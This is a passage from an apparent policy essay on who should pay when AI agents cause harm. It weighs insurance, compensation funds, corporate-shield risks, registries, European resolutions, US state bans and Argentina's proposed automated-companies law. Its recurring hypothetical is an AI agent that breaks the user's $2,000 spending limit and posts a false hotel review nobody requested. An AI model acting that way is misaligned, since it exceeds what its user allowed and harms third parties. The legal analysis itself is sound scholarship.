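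Insurance for AI agents may be harder to provide than car insurance. Most car crashes happen independently, but a bad update to one model could cause thousands of losses on the same day. In 2025 some American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from ordinary business policies. If a legislature made cover compulsory before insurers were willing to sell it, the requirement would in effect ban AI agents, so the government might have to share the largest losses at first. Making the system itself liable would not avoid this difficulty, because the same insurers would have to cover it.

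Vladeck also points to the American compensation fund for children injured by certain vaccines. A 1986 statute taxes each vaccine sale and uses the money to pay the injured, without requiring proof of fault. Families who think the payment is too low can sue the manufacturer, but the US Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the statute bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective. A fund can therefore pay victims quickly and still protect manufacturers from some lawsuits.

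Administrators of a general fund for harm caused by AI agents would have trouble deciding who qualified. Vaccine injuries are medical conditions, many of them listed in the vaccine compensation statute, whereas AI agents can cause harms ranging from a ruined reputation to a disappointing hotel booking. A fund would work better for a narrow group of claims, such as those involving an untraceable agent.

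Vladeck's alternative, suing the car, also depends on insurance. State law would require the car to hold its own policy, and a switch could disable the car if the policy lapsed. The manufacturer, suppliers and buyer might pay for the policy together, which Vladeck suggests may be fairer than charging only the makers. But states already make car owners buy insurance without treating their cars as persons. The switch is a good idea whether or not the car is a person, and a provider could use one to stop an uninsured AI agent from placing orders.

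### Whether users should pay for what they forbade

The trip buyer set a limit of $2,000 and never asked for a false review. If the buyer has to pay for both the overspend and the hotel's losses, setting a limit seems pointless. Vladeck similarly thinks the owner of a driverless car should not have to pay for an accident that had nothing to do with the owner's conduct. Making the system liable looks attractive because it seems to spare both the user and the victim, neither of whom is to blame.

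The usual reply is that the user chose to delegate the task and keeps the benefit when it goes well. Employers can't escape liability merely by forbidding the wrongful act, because otherwise any of them could avoid it by issuing written instructions. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a driver for an English bus company obstructed a rival bus, and the company was liable for the damage even though it had given its drivers written instructions not to do this.

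That reply is fair to a bus company, which earns money from thousands of journeys and can insure them all. It is less fair to a consumer who used an AI agent to save an hour of searching, had no way to test the system beforehand, and now owes a hotel $20,000. A travel business that runs 500 AI agents every day is much more like the bus company, even if it also told its agents never to post reviews.

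For consumers, the fairness argument is a good reason to protect the user, but it doesn't favour holding the software liable instead of the provider. The provider chose to offer the service and profits from it across all its users. Vladeck adds that if accidents are rare enough, insurance may be so cheap that the simplest option is to make owners buy it. Having to pay a $2 premium for something you forbade is a much smaller injustice than having to pay $20,000.

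The system's liability would not necessarily spare the user either. If the user has to put $1,000 in the AI agent's account, the user has paid in advance for part of the forbidden act. If the provider funds the account, it will probably pass some of the cost on to users. If the account is empty, the hotel bears the loss.

### How owners could use the system as a shield

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use artificial legal persons to protect themselves from liability. They also doubted that courts could hold an artificial person to account when it violated someone's rights. They accepted that a legislature could make software a legal person, but thought the problems would outweigh the benefits.

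Suppose a provider registers each of its AI agents as a separate legal person with $1,000. The hotel wins a $20,000 judgment against the agent that wrote the review but can collect only $1,000. The provider keeps its subscription income and registers another agent. If the provider had remained fully liable alongside the agent, the hotel could have collected the other $19,000 from the provider. The objection therefore applies when the system is liable instead of the people behind it, or when its share of liability reduces theirs.

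Businesses have used ordinary companies in the same way. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum legal insurance of $10,000. A man badly injured by one of the cabs sued the owner personally. New York's highest court held that carrying so little insurance was not enough to make the owner liable, and that any decision to require more belonged to the legislature. Piercing the corporate veil, which supporters of algorithmic corporations offer as a safeguard, would not have helped the injured man without evidence of worse conduct.

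Rich owners can be just as hard to reach. Several governments set up the International Tin Council to stabilise the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. The House of Lords held in 1989 that the member governments were not liable for its debts, because the Council was a separate legal person.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that legal personality would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that AI agents are entering those systems anyway. They argue that registering agents as algorithmic corporations would at least ensure that they had assets a court could find, owners on record and credentials the state could revoke.

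A registry works well against people who hide behind anonymous software, but less well against the taxi owner, whose identity and companies were already known. It can show that a company has only $1,000, but the hotel never chose to deal with that company and couldn't have demanded more.

A minimum capital requirement would help, though it would have to be much more than $1,000. Insurance can usually provide the same protection more cheaply. If an AI agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $20,000 loss, the expected loss is $20 a year. Covering the full loss with capital would mean leaving $20,000 in an account for years, while an insurer could pool the risk with thousands of others and charge somewhat more than $20 a year. The minimum should rise with the damage the system can do. New York's $10,000 was too low for a serious injury, and an AI agent that manages a company's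 payroll needs more cover than one that orders groceries.

A legislature could also keep owners and providers fully liable for any harm they could reasonably have prevented. A provider that left out an approval step would then owe the hotel the full $20,000, no matter how many systems it had registered as legal persons. The system's insurance would pay only where no person was at fault.

This combination largely answers Bryson and colleagues' objection. But it also removes much of the reason for making the system liable, because the legislature could get the same result by requiring the provider to insure against harm that is nobody's fault. Making the system liable would still have one practical advantage, since the hotel could claim against a single named policy without working out which of four companies to sue. Britain's rule for automated cars has the same advantage, because the victim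 can go straight to the insurer.

People might start more AI-run businesses if, as with ordinary companies, they could lose only what they had invested. That is a reasonable argument for limiting what those businesses owe lenders and suppliers, who can refuse to deal or charge more. It doesn't justify making a hotel that never agreed to the arrangement bear the losses they cause.

### Past non-human persons and the humans who ran them

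Shruti Rajagopalan argues in a 2026 article that legal personality is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents. According to its abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, the law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, from Roman associations to companies, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. All acted through human officeholders whom the law could "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". In India, for example, a temple's deity can own land, but a human manager looks after it and appears in court.

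Unlike an idol, which has legal status but can't do anything by itself, an AI agent can do a great deal but has no legal status. Sometimes no identifiable human is responsible for the agent either.

Legal personality can leave liability unclear even when the legal person has human guardians. In 2017 a court in the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons and named state officials as their guardians. The state government asked the Supreme Court of India whether the officials would have to compensate people harmed by floods. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling.

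Rajagopalan tests five kinds of liability rule, including negligence, strict liability and agency law, against three situations: a single company builds and deploys the AI agent, the developer and deployer are different but known, or neither can be identified. All five rules fail in the third situation because there is nobody to hold responsible. Rajagopalan writes that making the software a legal person would add only "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation". The victim could name the software in the caption, the heading of a lawsuit that lists the parties, but would have nobody to answer the claim, no money to collect and no way to stop the software.

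The argument that AI agents should be liable so that victims have someone to sue faces a serious problem. When victims most need a new defendant, the agent would probably have no assets to compensate them. If someone has registered the agent and put money behind it, there is usually a person or company the victim could have pursued anyway.

Rajagopalan's alternative draws on the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and haulage companies. It combines registration, identification and verification with proof of financial responsibility, records of the system's whole life and a power to suspend the system. Arbel and colleagues want several of the same things, but disagree with Rajagopalan about whether the registered party that owes the money should be a company run by software, or a person or business that remains answerable for the software. The difference matters most when the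 loss exceeds the money set aside.

Neither scheme can rely on dishonest operators to register, and some unregistered AI agents would still operate even if sellers and banks refused to deal with them. A fund like the Motor Insurers' Bureau would therefore still be useful for compensating their victims.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They argue that attributing an AI system's conduct to people achieves the practical results that supporters of legal personality want, without suggesting that software has moral standing. Criminal courts already use attribution in a similar way, since they can convict a company, which has no mind, by treating what its employees did and knew as its own acts and knowledge.

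They are right that a court doesn't need an artificial person to decide whose act an order was. But attribution helps less with the hotel's bill, because the user who placed the order may have no money. It also doesn't settle how a user and a provider should divide a loss that neither could have prevented. Those problems require strict liability and insurance.

Gervais and Nay also point out that, under the law of several American states, an AI system can already operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Because American states generally set no minimum capital for these companies, a user could form one, put $1,000 in it and let an AI agent sign contracts in the company's name. Bryson and colleagues' objection therefore applies to existing company law, even if no legislature ever makes an AI system a legal person.

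### Electronic persons in Europe and bans in American states

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics, as quoted in *The Phantom Agent*, asked the European Commission only to consider a special status "in the long run" for "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots". The same paragraph listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund as other options. It also suggested limiting the liability of manufacturers, owners and users who paid into a fund, which would have given them some of the protection that Bryson and colleagues feared.

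More than 150 experts in AI, law and related subjects signed an open letter against electronic personality in 2018. By October 2020 the Parliament had changed its position, stating in a new resolution that AI systems did not need legal personality because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It proposed strict liability for those who operate high-risk systems, with compulsory insurance and a limit of €2 million for death or injury. The Commission chose a narrower proposal about proving fault in 2022, then withdrew it in 2025. Most of what the Parliament proposed never became law.

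Some American states have ruled out legal personality for AI by statute: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws group AI with animals and parts of the natural environment, and Utah's list includes bodies of water, plants and the weather. They prevent a court from deciding on its own that an AI system can owe damages, but they don't determine who should owe them instead.

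The bans also don't clearly stop an AI system from running an ordinary company, because the company is the legal person and the software only makes its decisions. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors, and by making their owners or users responsible for the harm they cause. That would prevent the simplest use of an AI system as a shield against liability, although a consumer who had expressly forbidden the harmful act might reasonably think the rule too strict.

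### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government has proposed something much closer to an algorithmic corporation. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a reform of company law that would allow automated companies. Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* describes the reform as also giving shareholders much more freedom to set their own rules. According to El Cronista, existing Argentine law has no concept of a company without people, either as members or as representatives of member companies.

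CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that article 14 of the bill would require an automated company to declare its automation in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. The company would be liable with its own assets for harm that its AI agents caused. Arbel and colleagues approve of that liability rule but call the naming requirement "a label, not a leash". The bill has no registry of digital keys and does not require companies to disclose their real owners, so a victim might not discover which company's agent caused the damage. The hotel would face this problem with an anonymous review.

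Another weakness of the rule on assets is that a victim can recover only what the company has, unless it must also hold a minimum amount or carry insurance. A supplier who sees "Automatizada" in the company's name might ask for payment in advance, but a pedestrian hit by its delivery robot would learn the name only after the accident.

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told the Senate in June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The bill met reservations about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*).

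Press accounts disagree about whether the original bill required a responsible human. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reported in July that human shareholders would be optional but that a human would still have to answer for the company's debts. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported in August that the original text had not required a responsible person. The difference matters to a victim because making a human liable without limit for the company's debts would remove much of the liability shield.

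The government changed course on 19 August, when Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that every automated company would need a responsible person, so that someone could be held responsible if something went badly wrong. She suggested that the company's management should include at least one legal entity competent to control automated systems. The final wording was then still under discussion, and the full Senate was not due to vote before the second week of September.

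As iProfesional describes the change, the responsible person could be a human or another company. A large, insured company that specialised in supervising AI systems might be a good choice. But if the law let an owner appoint a second company with only $1,000, the victim could sue both companies but would recover very little more money. Bullrich's remarks also left open whether the responsible person would have to pay the automated company's debts or only supervise its software. A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados' *Ley de Responsabilidad Civil por Daños de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, would create civil liability rules for harm caused by AI systems, with the stated aim of ensuring that victims receive compensation.
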